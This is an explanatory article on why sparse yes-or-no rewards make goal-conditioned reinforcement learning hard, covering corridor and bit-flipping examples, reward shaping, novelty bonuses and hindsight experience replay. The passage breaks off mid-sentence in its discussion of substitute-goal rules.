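# Sparse rewards in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: why learning is hard and how an agent's reachable region grows

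## Goal-reaching tasks with yes-or-no rewards

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, learns to bring about whichever outcome a user specifies, such as a robot's gripper at a given point, a box at a given spot on a table, or a simulated animal at the far end of a maze. The agent receives the outcome as an input and acts, and a reward signal records whether the outcome came about. In the simplest form of the problem, the reward has only two values, one for success and one for everything else. Such a task is easy to specify but hard to learn when an untrained agent almost never succeeds, because every failure gets the same reward. Agents do still learn such tasks, often by mastering nearby goals first and then moving on to more distant ones.

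### States, actions and returns

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem as one in which an agent must learn by trial and error how to behave in a changing environment. The agent is the program that chooses actions. At each step, the environment is in some state *s*. For a robot arm, the state might consist of the joint angles and velocities and the position of whatever the arm is handling. The agent picks an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* (possibly with some randomness), and the agent receives a number, the reward *r*. An episode is a run of such steps from a starting state. The horizon is the maximum number of steps in an episode, or the number it takes to reach some goal. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for picking actions, and learning means changing the policy to collect more reward.

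More reward over what stretch of time? The usual measure is the return, a sum over all future steps in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.98, a reward 35 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

### Adding a goal

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a goal *g* as inputs, so it can choose different actions in the same state when the goal differs. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses "commanding" a goal to mean having the agent act towards it. The commanded goal is the one the policy receives while it collects an episode, and it may differ from the goal people ultimately care about. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), for example, evaluates its agent on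 a single target goal but commands many other goals as practice during training.

A goal usually specifies only part of the state. If the task is to push a box to a mark on the table, the position of the robot's elbow is irrelevant. The set-up therefore needs a map φ from each state to the goal it achieves. For the box task, φ(*s*) is the position of the box. The robot simulations that Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released with *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* output both the desired goal and φ(*s*) at every step, as "desired_goal" and "achieved_goal".

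The two will almost never match to the last decimal, which is why there is also a tolerance ε. The success set of a goal contains every state that comes close enough:

$$S_g = \{\, s : d(\varphi(s), g) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where *d* is a distance between goals. In the robot-arm tasks of Plappert and colleagues ε is 5 cm. Some goals don't fit this mould. Matthews and colleagues use a video game in which the goals include collecting wood and standing next to a tree. Many different states satisfy each of these, and one state can satisfy both, so no map to a single achieved goal exists. A yes-or-no test for each goal still works there, and a test is all that the reward requires.

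The reward looks at the state after the action:

$$r(s_t, a_t, g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_{t+1} \in S_g \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, uses a yes-or-no reward. Researchers call such a reward sparse because the agent rarely receives the value for success. A failed attempt gets the same reward whether it missed by a centimetre or by a metre.

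A common variant gives a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. If the agent reaches the goal on its *k*-th move and rewards are counted only up to that point, the 1-or-0 return is γ^(k−1). The 0-or-−1 return is −(1 − γ^(k−1))/(1 − γ), which is the 1-or-0 return divided by 1 − γ, minus a constant. The two rewards therefore rank policies in the same order, provided that an agent that never arrives keeps receiving −1 forever. With γ = 0.98 and a goal 20 moves away, a perfect run has a return of about 0.68 with the 1-or-0 reward and −15.9 with the 0-or-−1 reward, while a run that never arrives has a return of 0 or −50, respectively. The choice can still affect training. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, use the version with −1 because it typically makes training more stable, though they consider the other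 more natural.

Papers also differ in what happens after the agent reaches the goal, so the same score can mean different things. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), the episode ends at the goal, so the undiscounted sum of the 1-or-0 rewards is either 1 or 0, and its average is the success rate. In *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026) let the episode continue, give a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, and divide the total by the episode length. A score of 0.6 means that 60% of attempts succeed in the first paper, but that the agent spends 60% of its time at the goal in the second.

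Researchers use a signal as coarse as a yes-or-no reward mostly because more detailed rewards are laborious to design. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier project on stacking one brick on another, whose reward had five fairly complicated terms that needed careful weighting. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) points out that a yes-or-no reward needs no domain knowledge beyond the specification of the task.

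With the goal in place, the central quantity is the goal-conditioned value function, the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy towards *g*:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, r(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}, g) \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a \right]$$

Under the −1 convention, a higher Q means, roughly, that fewer steps remain to the goal. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2024) scales a success-only reward so that Q is the probability of finding the agent at the goal after a random number of steps, with smaller numbers more likely than larger ones.

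### From a table to a network

The idea of giving the goal to the value function as an input goes back at least to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), which introduced DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change over time. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains how it works. The agent keeps a table DG(*s*, *a*, *g*) of the expected number of steps from *s* to *g* if it starts with action *a*. After every move from *s* to *s′*, the algorithm shifts the entry towards one plus the smallest entry at *s′* for the same goal. (Without discounting, the Q defined above is the negative of this step count, to within one step.) The goal only determines which table entries the calculation uses, so a single move can update the entries for every goal, including goals the agent was not pursuing. Kaelbling reports that, with these additional updates,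 the algorithm learned changing goals from an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning, the standard method of the time.

A table of values needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. With 100 states, any of which can be the goal, and 4 actions, that is already 40,000 entries. A robot arm has infinitely many possible positions, so a table can't list them all. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a single function, such as a neural network, that takes a state and a goal and outputs a value, and tested it on goals that weren't in its training data.

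In function approximation, one set of shared parameters produces all the values, so an update for one state and goal also changes the values for others. This can give a network sensible values for combinations of state and goal it was not trained on, but it can also make an accurate value worse.

Modern agents call the learned estimate of Q the critic. In the design that Andrychowicz and colleagues use, a second network, the actor, holds the policy. For each recorded step the training procedure computes a target,

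$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s', g), g),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state where the agent ended up. It then shifts the critic's output for (*s*, *a*, *g*) towards *y*, and adjusts the actor towards actions with higher critic values. The estimates partly rest on other estimates. In a table, the effect of a first success therefore spreads backwards from the goal, one step per update.

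The recorded steps are stored in a replay buffer, from which training draws random batches. Much of this data comes from older versions of the policy, so learning from it requires an off-policy method, which can improve the current policy with data from another policy. On-policy methods can't do this. PPO, a widely used on-policy method that Pfammatter and colleagues chose, learns from the returns of trajectories that the current policy generates. Off-policy learning also lets an agent reuse an episode under a goal other than the commanded one, which is the basis of hindsight experience replay.

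The agent also adds noise to its actions while it collects experience, because a policy that always took its best-looking action would rarely find anything better. When actions are discrete, the agent picks one at random with a small probability ε at each step. When they are continuous, such as gripper movements, it adds a small random number to each.

### A corridor in two versions

One example is a corridor of 21 cells, numbered 0 to 20. The agent starts every episode in cell 0 and has two actions, "left" and "right". In each cell, one action is correct and moves the agent one cell forward, and the other sends it back to cell 0. The target goal is cell 20, which takes 20 correct moves in a row, but any cell from 1 to 20 can be the commanded goal. The map φ returns the number of the cell, and the tolerance is zero. An episode lasts 20 moves and succeeds if the agent enters the commanded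 cell at any point. One mistake therefore rules out cell 20 for that episode, whereas an agent heading for cell 3 has time for several tries.

In the plain version, the correct action is "right" in every cell. In the coded version, a coin toss for each cell before training decides whether "left" or "right" is correct there. For example, "left" might be correct in cells 0 and 3, and "right" in cells 1 and 2. This code stays the same in every episode, and the agent can learn it only by trying actions.

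Theorists have long used tasks like this, called "combination locks". *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the example back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong action leads to a dead end, while in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) it returns the agent to the start, as it does here. The coding has a precedent in "deep sea", a grid task from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where each state has its own random but fixed assignment of the two actions to left and right. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), which uses the same task, explains that the random assignment rules out shortcuts such as always choosing the same action.

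The two corridors differ in whether the agent can use that shortcut. In the plain corridor, a network that has learned to output "right" in cells 0 to 4 will probably output "right" in cell 5 too, and doing so in every cell solves the whole task. In the coded corridor, the correct actions in cells 0 to 4 give no information about the correct action in cell 5, so the agent has to discover the correct action in each cell separately. In both corridors, the path to cell 6 is the path to cell 5 plus one more move.

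### Three meanings of "can reach"

In one sense, a cell is reachable if some policy could get to it from the start within the horizon. This depends only on the environment, so training doesn't change it. In both corridors, all 20 cells are reachable in this sense.

The achieved set holds every goal the agent has reached at least once, on purpose or by accident, so it can only grow. Diaz-Bone and colleagues track this set explicitly. It starts with only the initial state, and in practice they maintain it through a replay buffer of the states the agent has visited.

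The reachable region is the set of goals that the current policy, when commanded, reaches at or above a stated success rate, such as 90%. It can shrink, because later updates can undo earlier learning. To limit this forgetting, Pfammatter and colleagues keep retraining their agent on tasks it has already solved.

These are easy to confuse. Suppose a lucky episode in the coded corridor takes the agent to cell 6. Cell 6 is now permanently in the achieved set, but the agent may still fail nine times out of ten when commanded to go there. The reverse can happen in the plain corridor. An agent that has never been past cell 8 may already go right whatever the command. Cell 12 is then in its reachable region, but not in its achieved set until the agent is commanded to go there and does.

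A trained policy can reach far fewer goals than its environment permits, even in a small world. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes agents trained on grids with a sparse goal reward. After training, the experimenters switched off all randomness in the policy and ran it towards each goal from every valid starting cell. For one learning method, average success ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 between training runs that differed only in random seed. The environment was the same in every run, and so were the goals that some policy could reach, so the whole spread came from what each run had learned.

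The frontier is the edge of the achieved set, where the agent has hit goals only rarely and reaches them unreliably. In the coded corridor just described, it lies around cell 6. Usage in the literature is looser. Pfammatter and colleagues define their frontier as the tasks on which the current policy's returns are neither very low nor very high. The theory in *DISCOVER* calls a goal "achievable" if it lies within a set distance of one the agent has already achieved.

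## Why a binary reward leaves the agent with nothing to learn from

Suppose the agent is told to reach cell 20 in every episode of a training run in the coded corridor. It almost never gets there, because it would have to guess 20 moves correctly in a row. Until it gets there once, both actions earn the same reward, so its guesses don't improve with practice. Some remedies address the first problem by making successes more frequent, while others address the second by making failed attempts informative.

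### Equal values for every action

Before the first success, every step in the replay buffer has a reward of −1. The critic's training target is then −1 plus γ times the estimate for the next state, whatever the state and whatever the action. Start with a table of zeros and update all the entries at once. After one sweep every entry is −1, after two sweeps −1 − γ, and after *k* sweeps

$$Q_k(s,a,g) = -(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

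With γ = 0.98, the values settle at −50, the return of a run that never reaches the goal. They do so from any starting values, because each sweep reduces the largest error to at most 0.98 times its previous size, so any initial differences between actions die out. Andrychowicz and colleagues clip the critic's targets to the range from −50 to 0, so an agent that has never succeeded ends up with every value at the bottom of that range.

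The policy can't learn from such a critic. In the actor-critic design, the actor's parameters θ move in the direction that raises the critic's output:

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s, \pi_\theta(s,g), g) = \nabla_a Q(s,a,g)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s,g)} \; \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,g).$$

If Q is the same for every action, the first factor is zero and so is the product. On-policy methods run into the same thing by another route. They make each action more or less likely in proportion to the return *R* that followed it. When *R* is the same for every action, the average update is

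$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s,g)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s,g)\, R = R\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s,g) = R\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A single sampled action still changes the policy slightly, but these changes average to zero. The same argument applies to the 1-or-0 reward, except that the values settle at 0.

A neural critic never gives every action exactly the same value. It might output −49.8 for "left" and −50.1 for "right", and the actor will shift toward "left". But that difference comes from the initial weights and sampling noise, and is unrelated to where the goal is.

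One success is enough to give the agent something to learn from, at least if it stores its value estimates in a table. If the buffer holds a single run that reached cell 20, replaying its 20 moves once, from last to first, raises the estimated value of the correct action in every cell well above −50. Nearly all the time needed to learn the corridor this way is spent getting that first success.

### The odds of a first success

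An agent that tosses a coin in every cell reaches cell 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰ per episode, or 1 in 1,048,576. At 20 moves per episode, the first hit takes about 21 million moves on average. Nearer cells are far easier:

| Commanded cell | Chance of a hit in a random 20-move episode |
|---|---|
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 in 171 |
| 15 | 1 in 9,362 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

Between cells 10 and 20, each extra cell cuts the chance of success by more than half, because the agent needs a longer run of correct moves and has less time left for a second try.

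In the coded corridor, no rule gives an untrained agent a better average chance than coin tosses in its first episode. The code is independent of anything the agent does, so its chance of success, averaged over all possible codes, is exactly 2⁻²⁰ under any rule. In the plain corridor, an untrained agent can do better, because a network whose random initial weights happen to favour "right" everywhere succeeds in its first episode.

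The standard example in the literature is a bit-flipping task from Andrychowicz and colleagues. The state is a row of *n* bits, and each action flips one of them. Every episode has a new random start and a new random target, lasts *n* steps, and succeeds if the row matches the target at any point. A second flip undoes any mistake, and the shortest solution is only *n*/2 flips on average. But the agent can visit at most *n* new states in *n* steps, and the target is equally likely to be any of the 2ⁿ rows, so the chance that random flips hit it is at most about *n*/2ⁿ.

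Random flipping reaches the goal in at most about 1 in 630 episodes for *n* = 13 and 1 in 27 billion for *n* = 40. The training schedule used by Andrychowicz and colleagues has 200 epochs of 50 cycles of 16 episodes, or 160,000 episodes in total. Over that many episodes, random flipping would reach the goal up to about 250 times at *n* = 13, three times at *n* = 20 and practically never at *n* = 40. Consistent with these estimates, DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, solved the task only up to *n* = 13 when it learned from the commanded goals alone. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that standard algorithms are bound to fail beyond *n* = 40 because they will never receive a reward other than −1.

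### When mistakes are cheap

Pitis and colleagues, citing earlier work by Osband and colleagues, write that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the horizon. This is true of the corridor, but it depends on what happens there after the agent makes a mistake.

Change one rule, so that a wrong move takes the agent back one cell instead of all the way to cell 0 (in cell 0 it stays put), and drop the 20-move limit. A coin-tossing agent now performs a random walk on a line. Let *T_j* be the average number of moves it needs to get from *j* cells away from the goal to *j* − 1 cells away. In cell 0, half the moves do nothing, so *T*₂₀ = 2. Everywhere else, half the moves go the wrong way and the agent has to make up two cells instead of one:

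$$T_j = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(T_{j+1} + T_j), \quad\text{so}\quad T_j = T_{j+1} + 2.$$

The times are therefore 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40, which add up to 420 moves. For a line of *d* moves, the total is *d*(*d* + 1), or about the square of the distance. The original corridor, also without the time limit, takes 2²¹ − 2 moves, or about 2.1 million. Doubling the length to 40 raises the line's total to 1,640 moves and the corridor's to 2.2 trillion.

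Whitehead (1991) analysed a more general version of this walk, in which a Q-learning agent starts with all values at zero and receives a reward only at the goal. Until it first reaches the goal, the agent is doing a random walk. Once more moves lead away from the goal than towards it, the search time grows exponentially with the maximum distance from the goal.

Even a small majority of wrong moves makes the search much longer. For an agent that starts 100 cells away, at the far end of the line, the recursion above gives 10,100 moves if random moves are equally likely to go either way. If 55% of them go the wrong way, it gives about 29 billion. Whitehead thought such an imbalance was likely in many interesting problems. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will make many more useless or harmful moves than helpful ones.

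Time limits matter too. With the 20-move limit restored, an agent on the forgiving line can reach cell 20 only by making 20 correct moves in a row, so its chance is again 1 in 2²⁰. A single mistake rules out success for that episode, because the agent is restarted before it can recover.

### Measured hit rates

Time limits can also be too long. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often an untrained policy hit the goal within 20,000 steps under different time limits. On a Franka robot arm, which had to bring its wrist camera close to a bean bag, the policy averaged 12.6 hits with a 3-second limit, 13.0 with 6 seconds and 7.8 with 30 seconds. Their explanation is that an agent with a poor policy can get stuck in uninformative states until a restart frees it.

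In their simulated tasks (catching a ball in a cup, and moving the tip of a two-joint arm to a target), the time limits that gave more hits before training also led to better learning afterwards. From this, Vasan and colleagues derived a working threshold of 10 hits per 20,000 steps. At this threshold, their replay buffer of 100,000 steps would contain at least 50 successes, and about one in eight random batches of 256 steps would include one.

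They then set up four tasks on real robots so that the untrained policy exceeded the threshold, averaging between 11 and 18.8 hits. All four robots learned to reach their goals from camera images after about 1 to 4.5 hours of experience. The goals were fairly lenient. For example, the Franka episode ended when the bean bag filled more than 12% of the camera image. These runs support the idea that 10 hits are enough, but since every task exceeded the threshold, they can't show that fewer would be too few. The bit-flipping results suggest that fewer can be enough. At *n* = 13, the largest size that DQN solved, random flips hit the target only about 2.4 times in 20,000 steps.

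In 20,000 moves, a coin-tossing agent in the corridor reaches cell 9 about 13 times on average, cell 10 about 6 times, and cell 20 0.001 times. A buffer of 100,000 steps would have about a 0.5% chance of containing a visit to cell 20.

Some robot tasks are at least as hard for a random agent as reaching the far end of the corridor. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) tested a uniformly random policy on three simulated tasks with a Sawyer robot arm: moving a block into a bin, putting a lid on a box and inserting a peg into a hole. The policy never succeeded in 75 million steps, or 600,000 episodes, of each task. It also never succeeded in 40 million steps in a spiral maze. A random agent in the corridor would have a 56% chance of seeing no success in 600,000 episodes. Success on the arm tasks may still be possible, since the results are compatible with any success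 rate below roughly 1 in 200,000 episodes, but for the learner such a rate is hardly different from zero.

### Rewarding progress

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. Researchers call such a reward dense because it varies at nearly every step, and they call adding this kind of guidance reward shaping. It works in bit-flipping. If the penalty at each step is the number of bits that are still wrong, the agent immediately learns whether a flip was good or bad. It would also work in the corridor, with the cell number as the measure of progress.

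On a robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues had no such luck. Their simulated arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. They tried rewards of the form

$$r = \lambda\,|g - x|^p - |g - x'|^p,$$

where *x* and *x′* are the object's positions before and after the action, λ is 0 or 1, and *p* is 1 or 2. With λ = 1 the reward is the progress made in that step, and with λ = 0 it is a penalty for the remaining distance. None of these rewards solved any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

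Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons why shaped rewards can fail. First, the shaped reward and the success test measure different things. Success depends on whether the object is within a certain radius of the goal at the end, while the shaped return adds up distances along the way. Second, shaping penalizes clumsy movements, and in some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all.

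A short calculation shows how that can happen. Take λ = 1 and *p* = 2. An agent that leaves the box alone gets a reward of 0. An untrained agent that bumps into it moves it by some random amount δ, and if δ averages to zero, the expected reward is

$$|g-x|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,|g-x-\delta|^2 = -\mathbb{E}\,|\delta|^2,$$

which is negative wherever the goal is. Until the agent can push with some precision, touching the box costs it reward. There is also a more basic problem. As long as the gripper is nowhere near the box, no movement of the gripper changes the distance from box to goal, so all actions look equally good again.

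In the two-joint reaching task of Vasan and colleagues, the distance from the fingertip to the target changes with almost every movement, and a distance reward did speed up learning. They compared three set-ups:

- a penalty equal to the distance, with a reward of 1 per step on target
- a reward of 1 per step on target and 0 elsewhere
- a reward of −1 per step until the arm reached the target and nearly stopped, which ended the episode

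The distance reward produced the fastest learning, and the reward of −1 per step produced the slowest and most erratic. But once trained, the policies that learned from the −1 reward reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. In the hard version, they even scored better on the distance reward than the policies trained on it. On two real robot arms, they had only a marginal advantage.

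The density of the reward may not explain all of this. The second set-up also uses a yes-or-no reward, and its policies also performed worse than those trained with −1 per step. Unlike the other two, the third set-up requires the arm to stop and ends the episode when it does, which may account for some of the gain. The comparison also uses a task where an untrained arm hits the target often enough for a sparse reward to work, so its results don't apply to a task with no hits in 75 million steps.

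Walls show most clearly how a distance reward can go wrong. Pitis and colleagues warn that straight-line distance misleads when there are dead ends. Suppose the agent is 1 metre from its goal, with a wall in between, and the only way round takes 40 steps at a distance of about 3 metres. The reward is minus the distance, and γ is 0.98. Standing at the wall forever has a return of −50. Walking round and then staying at the goal has a return of

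$$-3 \times \frac{1 - 0.98^{40}}{1 - 0.98} \approx -83.$$

The best possible policy under this reward is to stand at the wall, and more training won't change that. With the binary reward, standing still also has a return of −50, but the detour has a higher return of about −28.

There is a standard way to keep the guidance without changing the best policy, called potential-based shaping. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, for example one that is higher nearer to the goal, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the ordinary reward. Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel in pairs:

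$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every run from the same start therefore gets the same total bonus, whatever route it takes, so the detour is the best policy again. But the shaping doesn't make the detour any easier to find. When the agent backs away from the wall, its reward drops at first, and it recovers the loss only on the far side, where an untrained agent has never been.

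Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tried to avoid such problems by changing when the agent receives the bonus. Their agents start with only the sparse reward, and the potential-based bonus is added after one, two or three twelfths of training. Inspired by how toddlers learn, they wanted the agent to explore freely before the bonus guided it towards the goal. They compared this schedule with sparse rewards throughout, dense rewards throughout, and a switch from dense to sparse.

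On a reaching task with a UR5 robot arm, training with only the sparse reward gave a score of 0, and training with only the dense reward gave 64. Switching from sparse to dense gave 66, 66 and 94, depending on when the switch happened, while switching from dense to sparse gave 0 every time. The early sparse phase probably taught the agent little about its goal, since training with the sparse reward alone gave 0. If that phase helped, it presumably did so by providing more varied experience.

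The best switching time beat both single-reward baselines in every task that Park and colleagues report. The comparison slightly favors switching, because it uses the best of three switching times and each baseline had only one setting. On the UR5, two of the three times gave almost no gain over dense rewards. In a simulated lunar landing, one time gave the best score (169, against 143 for sparse and 140 for dense), and another gave 63, with enormous variation between runs. Moving from sparse to dense rewards can help, but the designer must tune the switching time and still supply a sensible distance.

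Andrychowicz and colleagues concede that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, but they say that finding it can take so much knowledge of the task that writing the policy by hand would hardly be more work. In the wall example, the right measure would be the number of steps remaining, which is what the critic was supposed to learn.

### Rewarding novelty

A designer who can't specify the direction of the goal can still reward the agent for going somewhere new. A penalty of −1 per step does this a little. In Whitehead's analysis, the reward was 0 everywhere except at the goal, so a value table that started at zero stayed at zero until the agent reached the goal, and the agent had no record of what it had tried. With −1 per step and the same starting values, an action loses value as soon as the agent tries it. In cell 0 of the coded corridor, the value of a wrong move drops to −1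 while the other action's value is still 0, so the agent tries the other action next. Both rewards rank finished policies identically, but the step penalty makes the agent search systematically before its first success, when it would otherwise wander blindly.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change of this sort, in the task representation or the initial values, makes search tractable in cases that earlier work had considered exponential. Their companion paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), shows that Q-learning with a reward of −1 per step and zero starting values reaches the goal in at most on the order of *n*³ steps in a deterministic world of *n* states where the agent can get from any state to any other. No method that starts without knowledge of the world has a better worst case. They describe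 a world in which any such method can need (*n*³ − *n*)/6 steps, which is 1,540 for 21 states.

The coded corridor is easier than that. An agent can repeat the moves it knows to be correct and try a new move in the first cell where it doesn't know the correct one. It then learns the correct move for at least one cell in every failed episode, so it reaches cell 20 by the 21st episode at the latest. Choosing moves by coin toss takes a million episodes.

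These guarantees require the values to be stored in a table. In a network, updates with a reward of −1 can also lower the values of actions that the agent has never tried, so those actions lose their advantage. Modern methods therefore often add an explicit bonus for novelty. For their robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a bonus proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of earlier visits to the same grid cell, a small region of object positions relative to the target. They searched over 44 combinations of bonus size and grid spacing. With the best one, the agent made some progress on sliding the puck and none on the other two tasks.

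"Hindsight Experience Replay" argues that a novelty bonus can't help with bit-flipping, because the agent already visits plenty of different states and there are too many to explore. The bound of *n*/2ⁿ already assumes that the agent visits *n* different states in every episode, which is the most that any novelty bonus could achieve. The target also changes from one episode to the next, so ruling out a state in one episode doesn't help in later ones. Even with a fixed target, an agent that never visited the same state twice would need an average of 550 billion steps at *n* = 40, about half as many as random flipping takes. The corridor, by contrast, has only 21 states, so an agent that seeks out new ones soon reaches the goal.

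## Learning from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards

An episode that misses its goal still shows one way to reach the place where it ends. Suppose the agent sets out for cell 20 and ends up in cell 3. Every step earns the same reward of −1 because the agent never reaches cell 20, but the same moves would count as a success if the goal were cell 3. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds that success to the replay buffer by treating cell 3 as if it had been the goal.

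### The procedure

The agent first collects an episode in the usual way, with the commanded goal *g* as an input to its policy. The training program then does the following:

1. It stores every move with the commanded goal, as (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*, *g*).
2. It picks one or more substitute goals *g′*. In the simplest version there is only one, the goal that the last state of the episode achieves.
3. It recomputes the reward of every move for *g′*, by checking whether *s′* lies in the success set of *g′*.
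4. It stores every move again, as (*s*, *a*, *r′*, *s′*, *g′*).

The learner draws random batches from this buffer and treats both kinds of entry alike. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the agent needs no extra experience. With one substitute goal per episode, at least half of the replayed episodes contain a reward other than −1.

A relabelled transition is still accurate even though the agent was pursuing a different goal, because the goal affects only which action the agent picks, not what the action does. "Left" in cell 0 leads to cell 1 whether the agent is heading for cell 3 or cell 20. The critic's target for the new goal, *r′* + γ*Q*(*s′*, π(*s′*, *g′*), *g′*), uses the action that the current policy would take next if given the goal *g′*. The target doesn't depend on why the agent took the recorded action *a*, so any off-policy method can learn from relabelled data.

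Changing the goal afterwards is harder with on-policy methods, because their updates assume that the actions came from the policy for the new goal. The exact correction is a product, over every move so far, of the action's probability under the new goal divided by its probability under the old one. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports these products for a robot-control model trained with GRPO, a method that compares the episodes in a group with one another. The median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6% of the products were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Xu and colleagues therefore correct only for the current move, where the median ratio was 0.94, and accept a small bias.

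### One relabelled episode

In the coded corridor, let "left" be correct in cell 0 and "right" in cells 1 and 2. The agent heads for cell 20, makes several mistakes, and is back in cell 0 after 17 moves. Its last three moves are "left", "right" and "right", which take it to cell 3. All value estimates start at −50, and rewards count only until the agent reaches the goal, so the target for the move that reaches it is 0.

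Take cell 3 as the substitute goal, replay the three moves from last to first, and set each estimate equal to its target:

$$Q(2,\text{right},3) = 0$$
$$Q(1,\text{right},3) = -1 + 0.98 \times 0 = -1$$
$$Q(0,\text{left},3) = -1 + 0.98 \times (-1) = -1.98$$

An agent now told to reach cell 3 goes left, right, right and arrives. The earlier mistakes also become informative. A wrong move in cell 0 leaves the agent there, so the move's value for reaching cell 3 becomes −1 + 0.98 × (−1.98), or about −2.94. That is roughly one move worse than the correct action, because the mistake wastes one move.

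The agent also passed through cells 1 and 2, so these can serve as substitute goals as well. After a replay of the last three moves with every cell that the agent reached later, the estimates are:

| Move | Goal: cell 1 | Goal: cell 2 | Goal: cell 3 | Goal: cell 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" in cell 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.98 | −50 |
| "right" in cell 1 | −50 | 0 | −1 | −50 |
| "right" in cell 2 | −50 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

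The last column hasn't changed, so in a table, relabelling this episode teaches the agent nothing about the goal it was given. Any benefit for cell 20 has to come from a network that shares parameters between goals, or from later episodes that get beyond cell 3.

### The 2017 experiments

Relabelling let DQN solve the bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. At 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows, and 160,000 episodes of 50 flips can visit at most 8 million of them. Almost every target was therefore a row the agent had never produced, so the network must have generalised from the rows it had seen. The task makes generalising fairly easy, since flipping a given bit has the same effect whatever the other bits are.

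Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same three robot tasks as in the tests of distance rewards (pushing, sliding and pick-and-place), but with a yes-or-no reward. In pushing, the simulated Fetch arm's fingers were locked so it couldn't grasp the box, and the target was a random spot within a 30 cm square. In pick-and-place, the target was 10 to 45 cm above the table. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. Each learning curve averaged five training runs.

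Without relabelling, the actor-critic learner solved none of the three tasks, even with the novelty bonus. With relabelling, it solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, even when the final position of the box was the only substitute goal. It needed a better rule for choosing substitute goals to come close to perfect on sliding. Relabelling also helped when the agent was given the same goal in every episode.

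Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. They had trained it on exact positions, so it was not robust to small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five trials.

### Which goals to substitute

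Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules. All but the first have a setting *k*, the number of substitute goals per move.

| Rule | Where the substitute goals come from |
|---|---|
| final | the last state of the episode |
| future | *k* random states that come after the move in the same episode |
| episode | *k* random states from anywhere in the same episode |
| random | *k* random states from the whole of training so far |

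Every rule except "random" worked almost perfectly on pushing and pick-and-place for every *k*. "Future" with *k* = 4 or 8 did best overall, and only "future" came close to solving sliding.

One advantage of "future" is that the episode always contains a route from the move to the substitute goal. Under "episode", the goal may lie in the past, and the recorded moves may lead away from it. Under "random", the agent may never have come near the goal in that episode, in which case the rewards are all −1 again.

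"Future" also picks nearer goals. Suppose an episode has 50 moves, each with a different outcome. A move with *m* states still to come gets the very next state as its substitute goal with probability 1/*m*, and then its reward is 0 straight away. Averaged over the episode, this happens to

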